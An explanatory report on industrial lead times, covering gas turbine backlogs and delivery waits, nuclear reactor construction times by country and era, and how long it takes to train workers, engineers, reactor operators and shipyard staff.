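Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) gives their order books for mid-2026.

| Maker | Backlog (GW) | What it counts | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 | orders and reservations | from 20 GW a year to 30 GW in 2030 |
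| Siemens Energy | 69 | orders | capacity for 15 more turbines, after about 30 added since 2025 |
| Mitsubishi | 35 | orders for large turbines | double the capacity of 2024 |

Jaffe also gives 32 GW for Mitsubishi, perhaps for a different date or range of turbines. The first two figures in the table are not directly comparable because GE Vernova's includes slot reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule for a customer who is not yet ready to order. According to Bloomberg's *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025), a reservation becomes an order after steps such as choosing a site and obtaining permits. Some of the 116 GW may therefore never become power stations. S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026) reported that Siemens Energy expected its total, including reservations, to reach 90 to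 100 GW by the end of September 2026. When both totals include reservations, the two companies are much closer than in the table.

GE Vernova had 50 GW of gas turbine orders and reservations in the spring of 2025 and reported 83 GW by the end of that year. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, gives 100 GW for March 2026 and 116 GW for June. In the quarter to June, the company signed 20 GW of new business and shipped 3 GW.

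Growth has since slowed. In late October 2026 GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, told investors that orders and reservations had fallen, according to Utility Dive's *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer* (2026). This may be the start of a decline, since Wood Mackenzie had forecast in April that orders would peak in 2026. But GE Vernova also had less to sell, because by the summer it had already sold more than half of its 2031 production and it was not yet ready to say when it would contract for 2032.

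### Why do quoted waits run from three years to more than five?

How long a gas turbine takes to arrive depends mostly on its size. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, puts the time from order to delivery at more than five years for large turbines and 18 to 36 months for small ones. He told Utility Dive that few factories in the world can forge the biggest parts, so small turbines have a shorter queue.

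Even a single company quotes different waits to different customers and at different times. In April 2026, a Siemens Energy sales executive said the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog* (Womack, 2026). In June the company said it was booked out until its 2028 financial year and that places in 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. In August it gave a wait of about three years. All three statements could be true if a few earlier places remain for certain models. Customers also pay extra for early delivery, so two buyers who order on the same day may wait different times.

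Dividing the backlog by annual production gives another estimate. Siemens Energy expected to deliver 15 to 16 GW in 2026, so its 69 GW of orders would take about four and a half years at that rate. This is longer than the quoted three years because output is rising and because some customers chose later delivery dates when earlier ones were still available. GE Vernova's 116 GW would take almost six years at 20 GW a year. If its capacity stays at 20 GW a year through 2027, then rises steadily to 30 GW in 2030, the company would clear the queue in early 2031, close to the dates it gives customers.

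The highest figures may exceed the shortest wait a buyer could get. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in mid-2026 that the company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, which implies waits of up to eight years. Argus' *Philippines, Vietnam face gas turbine shortage* (2025) also reports waits of up to seven or eight years. But a utility that signs a contract for 2034 may simply want the station then, even if it could get a turbine sooner. Five years to delivery is a reasonable central estimate for a large turbine ordered in late 2026.

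A power station may still be waiting for other equipment after its turbine arrives. POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports that large transformers and high-voltage switchgear, which connect the station to the grid, also have lead times of several years.

### Why don't the makers expand faster?

The supply of turbine blades is one physical limit on building gas power stations. The hottest blades spin in gas above the melting point of their metal, so they need internal cooling and ceramic coatings to stay intact. Foundries grow each of these blades as a single crystal, because ordinary metal slowly stretches and cracks along the boundaries between its crystals. Wood Mackenzie called single-crystal blades the industry's critical bottleneck, since only a handful of suppliers can make them in large numbers. Noble warns that adding suppliers too quickly could lead to poor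 quality and shorter-lived parts. The industry has also lost experienced staff, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *Myth* (2025).

Turbine makers also have reason to be cautious about expanding. Their last boom, in the early 2000s, collapsed and left them with factories they didn't need. In *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*, Luckow (2026) expects the world to add 96 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2030, then to settle at around 60 GW a year. A factory sized for the peak would lose more than a third of its work soon after opening. In 1940, toolmakers had the same fear of being left with unneeded capacity. An analyst quoted by Jaffe says GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW a year will depend on firm orders.

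Turbine makers have responded only moderately to high prices. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost almost three times as much by the end of 2027 as in 2019, while Luckow reports that the makers' plans could raise world production capacity by about 30% by 2030. If the turbine shortage began in 2024 and eases in 2030, it will have taken about six years to relieve, twice as long as the American machine tool shortage in the Second World War. A fall in orders could end the turbine shortage sooner.

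New suppliers offer some help. The Italian company Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American gas turbine market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

### What do buyers use instead?

According to Noble, 70% of the 846 gas turbines ordered worldwide in 2025 were smaller models, with a capacity below 100 MW. Luckow reports that American developers also favour simple-cycle stations and small combined-cycle ones because they are quicker to build. These stations burn more fuel per unit of electricity or cost more per megawatt, but Siemens Energy says its customers currently care more about speed than efficiency.

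Mobile turbines are faster still. They come on trailers, produce around 30 MW each and need little more than a level site, fuel and an electrical connection. South Australia had a statewide blackout in 2016. In August 2017 its government arranged to install nine mobile turbines with a total capacity of 276 MW, and they were ready about four months later. xAI used mobile turbines to start Colossus in 2024, before the local grid could supply enough power. Local groups later objected that many of the turbines had no air permits.

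These machines arrive quickly because they are already built. A leasing company can move a turbine from one customer to another in weeks, but once its whole fleet is in use, the next customer must wait for a new turbine to be made. Noble's figure of 18 to 36 months for a new small turbine is therefore the better guide for a large programme. One American firm, ProEnergy, rebuilds engines from retired airliners as 48 MW generators, but the supply of suitable engines limits how many it can make.

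Batteries can be almost as quick as mobile turbines. Tesla built South Australia's 100 MW Hornsdale battery after Elon Musk promised to finish it within 100 days or give it away. The official count began with about half the equipment already in place, and the battery was operating 63 days later, on 1 December 2017. The government had announced the deal in July, so the battery took 147 days from announcement to operation.

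Solar farms have no single slow component, and crews can work on many rows of panels at once. In 2016, Adani used thousands of workers to build a 648 MW farm at Kamuthi, in Tamil Nadu, India, in about eight months. The farm's average output is much lower than 648 MW because the sun doesn't always shine.

For example, a factory that needs 100 MW day and night would need about 400 MW of panels if they averaged a quarter of their capacity. To get through a 14-hour night, it would also need 1,400 megawatt-hours of storage, or about eleven batteries of Hornsdale's original size. Cloudy weeks would require more storage or a gas turbine in reserve. A buyer with enough land could probably install the panels and batteries within two years if they were in good supply, long before a large turbine ordered on the same day arrived. A project that needs the grid would still have to wait for a connection.

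The fastest option is to keep existing stations open. Noble notes that owners of old American coal units are postponing their closure while new turbines are on order.

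## How long does it take to build a nuclear power station?

The fastest national programmes build a large nuclear reactor in four to five years, and the slowest recent projects have taken seventeen. These times run from the first structural concrete, usually the slab under the reactor building, to when the reactor first supplies power to the grid. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which keeps the main database of the world's reactors, measures construction time the same way.

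Much of the lead time comes before builders pour the first concrete. The owner has to find a site, get a licence, dig the foundations and order the largest steel parts. Few presses in the world can forge the biggest pieces of a reactor vessel, the thick steel pot that holds the fuel, so buyers order these pieces years ahead. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013), in *Nuclear reactors’ construction costs*, put the whole process at 10 to 15 years from the start of planning.

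The measured construction time also ends at grid connection, before the plant reaches full output. Zhangzhou 1, in China, joined the grid in November 2024 and entered commercial operation about a month later. Flamanville 3, in France, joined the grid in December 2024 and took roughly another year to reach full power.

The IAEA's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025) gives these median construction times, in months:

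| Joined the grid | World | Japan | South Korea | China | India | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–95 | 82 | 46 | 61 | 73 | 120 | 93 |
| 1996–2000 | 121 | 42 | 56 | – | 122 | 124 |
| 2001–05 | 59 | 47 | 54 | 59 | 64 | – |
| 2006–10 | 77 | 53 | 51 | 68 | 81 | – |
| 2011–15 | 68 | – | 56 | 67 | 123 | – |
| 2016–20 | 91 | – | 103 | 68 | 170 | – |
| 2021–23 | 102 | – | 124 | 80 | 123 | – |

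The IAEA labels the last period 2021 to 2024, but its count of 17 reactors matches the connections up to 2023. Many of the figures rest on only one or two reactors. The world median also fluctuates because old, interrupted projects count in the period when they finish. Very late reactors affect averages more than medians. Visualizing Energy's *Global nuclear reactor construction starts and duration, 1949-2023* gives an average of 9.4 years for 2013 to 2022, well above the medians for those years.

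### Which countries built fastest?

Japan has the best record for building quickly. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, a large reactor on the west coast, took about 39 months, from November 1992 to January 1996, even though it was the first of its design in the world. The companies had spent years finishing the design before they poured any concrete, and their crews came from other reactor sites.

Japan's build times are short partly because they are counted from the start of construction, by which time most arguments over the site had ended. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) points out that Japanese utilities regularly withdrew proposals when local people objected, and went ahead only in places that had agreed to host a reactor. Nearly half of their attempts to find a site failed. The medians also leave out two Japanese reactors, begun in 2006 and 2010, that stalled after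 the 2011 Fukushima accident and were still unfinished in 2026.

South Korea, which had built reactors steadily for decades, took 51 to 61 months to build one until 2015, then roughly twice as long. The newer reactors were bigger and had a new design, and builders had to replace control cables after investigators found that suppliers had faked the test certificates.

France began its main programme in 1974, after the first oil crisis. The state utility, EDF, managed construction itself and bought its reactors from a single supplier. It built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts (MW), then 20 of 1,300 MW and 4 of a larger type, the N4. Reactors begun before 1980 took an average of 6.2 years to reach commercial operation, and later ones took 9.0. The French entry for 1996–2000 in the table covers the four N4 reactors, which took a median of more than ten years. They had serious technical problems,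 and *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) calls the decision to build them the most problematic of the French programme.

China has built reactors at close to France's early pace, while building far more at once than any other country today. It had 37 of the 77 reactors under construction worldwide in July 2026, according to the IAEA's *Under Construction* (2026).

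### Did Three Mile Island slow American reactors down?

In the United States, Vermont Yankee took about five years to build and Watts Bar 1, in Tennessee, took more than 23. The American average was 9.3 years, the longest average among the six countries that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared. Japan averaged 4.1 years, South Korea 4.9, France 6.5, Canada 7.1 and Britain 8.6.

American nuclear regulations had begun to change well before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, which is the usual explanation for longer construction times. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs station in Maryland forced the government to revise its regulations, which affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing, according to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* The number of federal safety guidelines rose from three in 1970 to 143 in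 1978. Diablo Canyon, in California, was practically complete in 1973 but did not start commercial operation until 1985, after its owner had strengthened it against earthquakes. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that the Three Mile Island accident lengthened American construction times by 31% in one sample and about 55% in another.

A new rule delays a nuclear plant most when it arrives partway through construction. Before work starts, engineers can add stronger supports for a pipe by changing a drawing, but once the pipe is in place, a crew has to remove and redo finished work while the electricians and painters who come next wait. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (2026) models an American reactor that takes 98 months to build, compared with 72 for a well-run project. Rework and low productivity account for about 17 of the 26 extra months. Late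 deliveries account for the other nine, but only because the model includes no other cause of delay.

As with TVA's coal stations, owners probably chose some of the delay in the late 1970s. The usual reason was slower growth in demand, and high interest rates were another.

### Why were the recent Western reactors so late?

| Reactor | First concrete | Joined the grid | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
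| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | March 2022 | 200 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | December 2024 | 204 |
| Vogtle 3, US | March 2013 | spring 2023 | 121 |
| Vogtle 4, US | November 2013 | March 2024 | 124 |
| Hinkley Point C 1, UK | December 2018 | unfinished in July 2026 | more than 90 |
| Zhangzhou 1, China | October 2019 | November 2024 | 61 |
| Zhangzhou 2, China | September 2020 | November 2025 | 62 |
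| Rajasthan 7, India | July 2011 | March 2025 | 163 |

The builders of Olkiluoto 3 and Flamanville 3 expected each to take about five years. Cost estimates for new reactors still usually assume this, according to Imperial College London's *Construction delays make new nuclear power plants costlier than ever*. ENR's *Energy Market Analysis* reported a target of June 2027 for Hinkley Point C, which would have meant eight and a half years of construction. EDF has given up that target.

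All the Western reactors in the table used new designs. Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Hinkley Point use the EPR, a French design bigger than any earlier reactor, and Vogtle uses the American AP1000. China built both designs. Its first EPR, at Taishan, took 103 months, and its first AP1000, at Sanmen, took about 110. China's median at the time was 68 months, so the new designs added about three years even for experienced builders. Olkiluoto took eight years longer than Taishan, which the design cannot explain. This comparison may slightly overstate China's advantage, because Taishan started four years after Olkiluoto and its builders could learn from the mistakes there.

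Lost experience probably accounts for much of the rest. Construction began on 43 reactors worldwide in 1976 and on none in 1995. In the meantime, welders and engineers retired, and suppliers stopped making parts to nuclear standards. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) notes that recent projects in its member countries had to rebuild their supply chains. Workers at Olkiluoto, Flamanville and Vogtle were in effect learning the work as they built the plants.

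Lessons from building one reactor help with a second only if the second starts late enough to use them. Vogtle 4 started eight months after Vogtle 3 and took slightly longer to build. By the time managers knew what had gone wrong at Vogtle 3, much of Vogtle 4 was already built. South Carolina utilities started two more AP1000s in 2013 but abandoned them in 2017, so tables of construction times will not include them.

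Work on some of the longest projects stopped for years. Argentina's Atucha 2 took 33 years because money ran out, and Ukraine has two unfinished reactors that date from the 1980s. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, says in *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) that most reactors under construction for more than ten years have been suspended at some point. The only exception is an experimental reactor in India. The length of such projects largely reflects politics and finance, and is almost no guide to how long the work takes.

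The same page contrasts two reactors that joined the grid in 2025, Zhangzhou 2 after 62 months and Rajasthan 7 after 163. It says China's shorter time is consistent with the benefits of building standard designs in series. That is probably right for China, but India was also building a standard design. It started four 700 MW reactors of the same type within about a year, in 2010 and 2011, so the builders had no finished one to learn from. The first took 123 months and the second 159. An earlier Indian reactor, Tarapur 4, had taken only 64.

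A standard design does not guarantee fast construction in China either. Fangchenggang 4 took 88 months to build. It is a Hualong One, the same broad type as the Zhangzhou reactors, but belongs to a different company.

### What can statistical studies separate?

Csereklyei, Thurner and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of economic growth, oil prices*, analysed 709 reactors begun between 1951 and 2013 and found a median construction time of 72 months. The study used a survival model, which estimates the chance that a reactor still under construction will join the grid in the next month. The model can include unfinished reactors, which a simple average would have to leave out.

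In any given month, a French 900 MW reactor under construction was about 1.9 times as likely to be completed as an early American boiling-water reactor, after allowing for size, date, region and other factors. The Chinese reactors derived from the French design also appeared to be built faster, though that result could be due to chance. South Korea's standard reactors showed no clear advantage. Construction was quicker in richer countries and in periods of economic growth. It was also up to seven months shorter when oil prices over the first five years were 10% higher, presumably because owners who expected to sell expensive electricity pushed harder to finish.

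When ten more reactors were under way in the same country, each reactor's monthly chance of completion was about 15% lower, which should worry anyone who wants to build many at once. Suppliers may have been overloaded. But the United States built the most reactors and also the most varied, so the result may partly reflect the confusion in its programme.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tested the effect of design variety on construction time with a regression on 286 reactors in six countries. They measured variety with an index that equals 1 when every reactor under construction in a country has the same design and falls towards 0 as the number of designs grows. The index averaged 0.15 in the United States and 0.67 in South Korea. They estimated that moving from the American figure to the Korean one would shorten construction by 14–22%. The actual gap in construction time between the two countries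 was 47%, so variety explains some of the gap but not most of it. A reactor 10% larger took about 3% longer to build.

In their smaller sample, of American and French reactors, the cost fell by about 12% when a firm built a second reactor of the same model, but there was no sign that construction took less time. Firms may have used their experience to employ fewer people instead of finishing sooner.

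The two studies disagree about the effect of Three Mile Island. Csereklyei and colleagues found no significant effect, but they estimated a single effect for the whole world, and their estimate is imprecise. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimated a separate effect for the United States, where it was much stronger. Their result is more believable for American reactors, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

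*Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* tested whether local opposition slows construction when regional governments have more power. It measured the time to commercial operation, excluding periods when work had stopped completely. A typical increase in regional power was associated with about eight more months of construction. The link was no longer statistically significant when the study compared only reactors of the same model, but this comparison had few cases because many models exist in just one country or a few similar ones.

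In all three studies, the possible causes of fast or slow construction are hard to separate. In the 1970s American reactors grew larger, safety rules multiplied and demand weakened at the same time, so no regression can cleanly divide the delay among them. In France, the design, the builder and the government's support were all introduced together. The studies give good evidence that large, varied programmes are slow, but much weaker evidence of how many months a government would save by changing one rule.

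### What fills the four or five years?

A fast reactor project of about 60 months goes roughly like this:

| Months after first concrete | Main work |
|---|---|
| 0–28 | foundations, thick concrete walls and the steel lining of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in after an accident |
| 26–34 | dome, reactor vessel and steam generators |
| 30–48 | pipes, pumps, cables and instruments |
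| 46–55 | tests without nuclear fuel |
| 55–60 | fuel loading, start of the chain reaction and connection to the grid |

The order of the big steps is hard to change. The walls must be strong enough to hold heavy equipment before crews install it, and welders cannot join the main cooling pipes until the reactor vessel and steam generators are exactly in position. They weld the thick steel in many thin passes, and inspectors check the joints for hidden cracks. Only a few people can work on one pipe in a small room, so adding workers soon stops speeding up the job.

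Testing then takes about a year. Engineers first fill the cooling system with cold water above its working pressure to look for leaks. Next they heat it to working temperature, using the friction of its own pumps, and check that pipes expand as they should and valves close on time. They have to fix any faults before fuel goes in. The last step, from starting a chain reaction to joining the grid, took no more than about three months for each of the six reactors connected in 2024.

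Builders can overlap much of the rest. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, they assembled large sections on the ground and lifted them in with a very large crane before closing the roof, so installation did not have to wait for the building to be finished. Construction there took 39 months, which is the best evidence of the minimum time for a large reactor. The steps that must be done in sequence probably take a little over three years, assuming a finished design, practised crews and parts that arrive on time. Trial running at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 added another nine months before commercial operation.

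Repetition has kept construction times short without reducing them much further. Japan's median times stayed between 42 and 53 months for two decades, and China's rose. One reason may be that much of the work happens on site, where a crew may pour a given foundation only once in several years. A factory can improve a process it repeats every week, but factory-made equipment accounted for only about a fifth of the basic cost of a typical American reactor of the 1980s.

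Military urgency sped up reactor construction. Calder Hall in England, which made electricity as well as plutonium for weapons, took three years to build, from 1953 to 1956, but each of its reactors produced only about 50 MW. The wartime reactors at Hanford had no turbines or containment buildings. The shortest construction time in Csereklyei and colleagues' data is 22 months, almost certainly for another small, early reactor.

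Small size alone does not seem to be enough to make a reactor quick to build today. China began building Linglong One, a 100 MW reactor meant to be simpler and quicker to build, in July 2021. By the end of 2025, 53 months later, it had not joined the grid, and Japan's fastest large reactors took less time than that. Linglong One is the first of its kind, so later copies may well be faster to build. Argentina began building a 25 MW prototype in 2015 and was still building it in July 2026.

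## How long does it take to train production workers, engineers and process specialists?

A recruit can learn a single production task in two or three months. A toolmaker or reactor operator needs four or five years, and an engineer needs about eight, including the degree. Supervisors and designers at naval shipyards often need ten or more. These times to proficiency run from the start of training until a person does the job unsupervised at the normal standard.

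| Job | What counts as proficient | Time to proficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lens grinder, simpler tasks only (1940s) | does the assigned tasks | 6 weeks to 5 months |
| Coremaker in an engine foundry (1941) | does first-class work on one type of core | 8 weeks |
| Machine operator in an engine plant (1941) | qualifies to run one machine | 10 to 12 weeks |
| Chip engineer, TSMC Arizona | completes training at a working plant in Taiwan | 1 to 1½ years, after a degree |
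| Reactor operator, US | holds a federal licence for one plant | 4 to 5 years, or about 2 with earlier reactor experience |
| Toolmaker | completes an apprenticeship | 4 to 5 years |
| Lens grinder, whole trade (1940) | masters every operation | about 5 years |
| Engineer, US | qualifies for a licence to practise independently | about 8 years, including a degree |
| Naval shipyard supervisor | runs a crew in a skilled trade | roughly 8 to 12 years |
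| Submarine designer | takes charge of part of a new design | 10 years or more |

The last two rows are rough estimates based on the usual career path. The other rows also differ in how strict their requirements are. A reactor operator has to pass an examination, while an apprentice mostly has to serve the time, and a quick learner may be good at the job well before the apprenticeship ends.

### How did wartime plants train recruits in weeks?

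In 1941, the American aircraft engine maker Wright Aeronautical needed 10,000 workers for a new factory at Lockland, Ohio. It couldn't find enough skilled machinists, so it split their jobs into single operations and taught each recruit one. The timetable comes from a government case study written at the time, the Office of Production Management's *Meeting the Need for Skilled Workers in a New Airplane Engine Plant*.

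Trainee machine operators spent one week on drawings, arithmetic and measuring instruments, three weeks learning to run one machine, and then six to eight weeks on the production line beside an experienced operator. Most of the work had to be accurate to within two ten-thousandths of an inch, but operators followed detailed instructions that required little judgement. One sheet divided the drilling and finishing of a single hole into 24 steps, from the purpose of the holding frame to how to put the part down. Coremakers, who shape the sand cores that leave hollows in a metal casting, took eight weeks to reach a first-class standard on one kind of core.

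Wright's recruits were better prepared than most. The company tested them before hiring and took only high-school or vocational-school graduates onto the machine courses. Many of the recruits at its own school had spent two or more years in college. Other companies could hardly be as selective, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimated Labor Requirements for the Aircraft Industry* (1940) projected that the industry would add 250,000 workers in ten months.

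Staffing the whole plant took much longer than training one operator. Wright wanted 5,200 beginners, and two schools together supplied 100 a week. At that rate, the last would finish school in the summer of 1942, about a year after the first, but Wright planned to run the plant at full capacity from January that year. More classrooms and instructors could have closed this gap, since it came mainly from the schools' capacity rather than how fast people learned.

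The most quoted case from the period is that of lens grinders. In the summer of 1940 American arsenals and navy yards needed 350 of them, and learning the trade took about five years. The Training Within Industry service (TWI), a new government agency that helped war contractors train their own workers, was given the job of finding them. According to *The TWI Facilitator's Guide*, the service cut the training to five months and, by 1945, to six weeks. AllAboutLean's *More on TWI Programs*, which cites the service's own final report, gives less than four months. The accounts may describe different years or different groups of workers. "A few months" is a safer figure than six weeks. The Wright timetable is better evidence than either account because it comes from a document of the time and lists what each stage contained.

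The five-year and six-week training times are also for different jobs. *How to Quickly Multiply Skilled Workers*, which summarises a 1946 account by the service's director, says that lens grinding involved twenty operations, only a few of which needed great precision. The service proposed to teach recruits the fourteen easier ones and leave the rest to the existing experts, so recruits were never expected to learn the whole trade.

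Better teaching also helped. *TWI 監督者訓練プログラム導入の歴史的意義* (大塚, 2013) describes how the service listed the fourteen steps of making gunsight prisms in production order, then rearranged them in the order a beginner could best learn them. The fourth production step, for example, came second in training because it was only clearing and cleaning. For each step, experienced workers picked out the few points that decided whether the work succeeded. In rough grinding, these included counting the strokes, pressing moderately and watching the length of each pull.

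The service then taught this method to supervisors in a ten-hour course, which more than a million people completed. Huntzinger's *The Roots of Lean* reports that 48% of the plants reporting results in May 1943 said they had cut training time by a quarter or more, and that all of them did by September 1945. This evidence is weak because plants chose to join and assessed their own results, and there was no comparison group. Even so, "a quarter or more" is far from the 98% cut implied by the lens-grinder story, most of which probably came from making the job smaller.

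### How fast can a country train engineers?

Splitting up machinists' work increased the need for people who could plan the 24 steps, design the frame that held the part and work out why a batch had failed inspection. About 350 of the 600 supervisors and key workers at Lockland came from Wright's older factories. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was one of the main limits on how fast the American aircraft industry expanded. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and over 100,000 each five years later.

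An engineer's job is hard to split because the decisions depend on one another. A thinner part saves weight but may need a stronger alloy, which may need a different press and a new supplier. In the United States, an engineer normally spends four years on a degree and another four in supervised practice before qualifying for a licence, though many never apply for one because their employer takes responsibility for their work. Eight years is therefore a better estimate of when an engineer can be left in charge than of when one becomes useful, which for most is within months of graduating.

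During the Second World War, American universities shortened the degree by teaching through the summer, so that eight terms, at three a year, took two years and eight months. The time saved came mainly from holidays, so universities could not shorten the degree again in the same way. The first students to start after Pearl Harbor still did not graduate until the second half of 1944.

To train people faster, the US government paid colleges to run short courses under a programme that began in late 1940 and was later named Engineering, Science, and Management War Training (ESMWT). By 1945 it had recorded nearly 1.8 million enrolments at more than 200 colleges. American universities were awarding well under 20,000 engineering degrees a year when it started, but an ESMWT enrolment was not comparable to a degree. Most of the courses lasted weeks or a few months, often in the evening, and covered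 one subject such as engineering drawing, radio or the inspection of materials. Many students already had a technical job and needed one more skill for promotion. Some enrolled several times, and others dropped out.

The aircraft company Curtiss-Wright, Wright Aeronautical's parent, went further and, from February 1943, sent several hundred women to seven universities for ten months of full-time engineering study. They then worked on drawings, tests and calculations, which left the company's engineers more time for design. This applied the lens-grinder solution to the more routine part of an engineer's work. The program raised the output of existing engineers but did not produce many new ones.

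The Soviet Union went from about 47,000 engineers with degrees in 1928 to about 290,000 in 1941, a net gain of nearly 19,000 a year. Universities produced more graduates than that, but some of them replaced engineers who had died, retired or left the profession. Around 1930 the government shortened many courses to as little as three years. It began lengthening them again in 1932, after complaints that graduates knew too little outside a narrow speciality. Factories also gave engineering posts to experienced workers without degrees. By the end of the 1950s the country was graduating around 100,000 engineers a year, compared with about 38,000 in the United States, though many Soviet engineers did work that Americans would have given to technicians.

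South Korea's engineering workforce grew at a similar rate from a smaller base. Its manufacturers employed about 4,400 engineers in 1960 and 45,000 in 1980, and by about 1990 its universities were awarding nearly 30,000 engineering degrees a year. Korean companies also trained employees abroad. The steelmaker POSCO sent around 600, mostly to Japanese steelworks, before its first plant opened in 1973.

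The number of engineers doubled about every five years in the Soviet Union and about every six in South Korea, though one count covers the whole economy and the other only manufacturing. Both governments gave industrial growth a very high priority, but neither doubled its number of engineers in much less time than it takes to educate an engineer. This was partly because universities had to train lecturers before they could admit more students.

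### Chip engineers, reactor operators and toolmakers

Process specialists keep a particular kind of plant running. They usually learn a general subject first, then spend a year or more learning how one plant behaves.

TSMC sent about 600 American engineers to its factories in Taiwan for 12 to 18 months before they started work in Arizona. The training takes this long partly because mistakes are slow to show. An advanced chip goes through more than a thousand steps over roughly three months, and a fault from an early step may not appear until the final tests. An engineer who adjusts a machine may therefore wait about three months to learn whether the change worked, which allows about six such rounds in 18 months.

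Simpler jobs in the same plant take far less time to learn. Community colleges near Phoenix teach the basics of a chip technician's work in ten days, which is enough for someone to get hired and start work. Learning to find out why one machine in forty is producing slightly worse wafers takes much longer.

TSMC did the training in Taiwan while it was still building the Arizona plant, so most of it probably added nothing to the lead time. It could do this because it already had working plants of nearly the same kind. TSMC also moved experienced staff to Arizona, where about half of the 2,200 people on site in the summer of 2024 had come from Taiwan.

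Civilian reactor operators in the United States usually work at a power station for two or three years before taking a course that lasts 18 months to two years. The federal regulator sets written and practical examinations, and the licence is valid for only one plant. Before applying, candidates must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or to the rate of its chain reaction, on the real plant or an approved simulator.

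The US Navy trains its enlisted reactor staff in about a year and a half, partly because it divides the job among specialists in the reactor's controls, electrical systems and machinery. They all still have to qualify on their own ship. Many later move to civilian power stations, so those stations can fill some posts in two years instead of four or five.

Waiting for licensed operators can delay the start of a finished reactor. The first unit at Barakah, the United Arab Emirates' first nuclear power station, was essentially built by the spring of 2018, but fuel was not loaded until March 2020. When the owner announced the delay, it said the operators needed time to complete their preparation and get the regulator's approval. Training doesn't explain the whole delay, because the regulator's other checks took up part of those two years. Still, South Korea's experienced state utility could supply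 a reactor faster than the owner could assemble a licensed crew to run it.

Toolmakers make the dies, jigs and gauges that other workers use. Their apprenticeship usually takes four or five years in the United States and three and a half in Germany. They seldom make the same thing twice, so they can't learn the trade by drilling a single task. A toolmaker has to plan the order of the cuts, foresee how the steel will warp when it is hardened, and avoid a late mistake that would ruin a month's work. Wright Aeronautical trained machine operators in 12 weeks, but it brought a few toolmakers from its old factory in New Jersey and planned an ordinary apprenticeship for the rest.

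### How long does it take to replace a shipyard's senior staff?

Naval shipyards need people who have worked on a ship from the first drawings to sea trials. A large warship takes five to ten years to build, so even a long career covers only a few ships.

A beginner in shipbuilding can become useful quickly. The US Navy pays for a 16-week course in Danville, Virginia, that teaches welding, machining and similar skills to future submarine workers. A full apprenticeship takes at least four years, and some at Newport News, the country's largest naval shipbuilder, last up to eight. Workers then typically spend several more years in the trade before running a crew, roughly eight to twelve years after they started. A ship designer needs a degree and experience on at least one earlier ship before taking charge of part of a new one.

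Recent official estimates mostly give the number of workers needed, not the time it takes to train them. In 2024 the US Navy expected the submarine industry to need about 140,000 new workers over ten years. In a plan from the same year, the British government estimated that the civil and military nuclear industries, including submarine building, would need about 40,000 more people by 2030, and proposed doubling the intake of apprentices and graduates. An apprentice who started under the plan in 2025 will finish around 2029 and could be running a crew by the mid-2030s, so the plan will supply junior staff this decade but supervisors only in the next.

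Britain's first Astute submarine entered service in 2010, more than four years late, partly because the shipyard at Barrow had lost senior staff. The yard designed the Vanguard submarines in the 1980s, then went more than a decade without a comparable design job and cut its workforce by thousands. When work began on Astute, the next class, many of the designers had left and those who remained had to learn new design software as they went. The government had also given the company responsibilities that the Ministry of Defence used to carry, which added to the problems.

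Building a design workforce from nothing takes longer still. In 2011 the research organisation RAND estimated that Australia would need about 1,000 skilled engineers and draughtsmen, in industry and government, to design a conventional submarine at home, and that it could build up this workforce in 15 to 20 years. This is longer than it takes to train one designer because the team's members must learn from each other and from at least one real project.

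### Why doesn't more money shorten the training?

Trainees need a running plant to practise in. Before the Lockland factory opened, Wright's own course for machine operators took three months. Once production began, the company cut it to four weeks because recruits could learn the rest on the line. Staff for a country's first plant of a given kind have no line to learn on, so they have to practise elsewhere or wait. The US Navy keeps old submarines tied up at a pier in South Carolina, at considerable expense, so that trainees can practise on their reactors.

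Teachers are scarce for the same reason that workers are. Even if a company pays its experts more, the hours they spend teaching leave fewer for production. According to 大塚, TWI's New Jersey branch found in 1941 that foremen were overwhelmed with teaching and that schools outside the factories met only about 5% of the need. At Wright's old plant, some departments lost so many good workers to better posts that the company had to suspend promotions several times in three years.

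To see how this limits growth, suppose a country has 800 toolmakers who can each teach one apprentice at a time. If nobody retires or drops out, it will have 1,600 toolmakers after four years, 3,200 after eight and 6,400 after twelve. American machine tool output also rose eightfold, but in three years. With machine operators who learn in 12 weeks, the same one-to-one teaching would multiply the workforce by eight in 36 weeks. If each toolmaker took three apprentices, the country would have 3,200 toolmakers in four years instead of eight, but the existing toolmakers would get much less of their own work done, and the first new ones would still take four years to train.

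Turnover among recruits makes this worse. In 2025 a US Navy official told Congress that some shipyards were losing more than half their new workers in the first year. If half leave, experienced workers have to start training 200 people to keep 100. Money probably does help here, because higher pay persuades people to stay.

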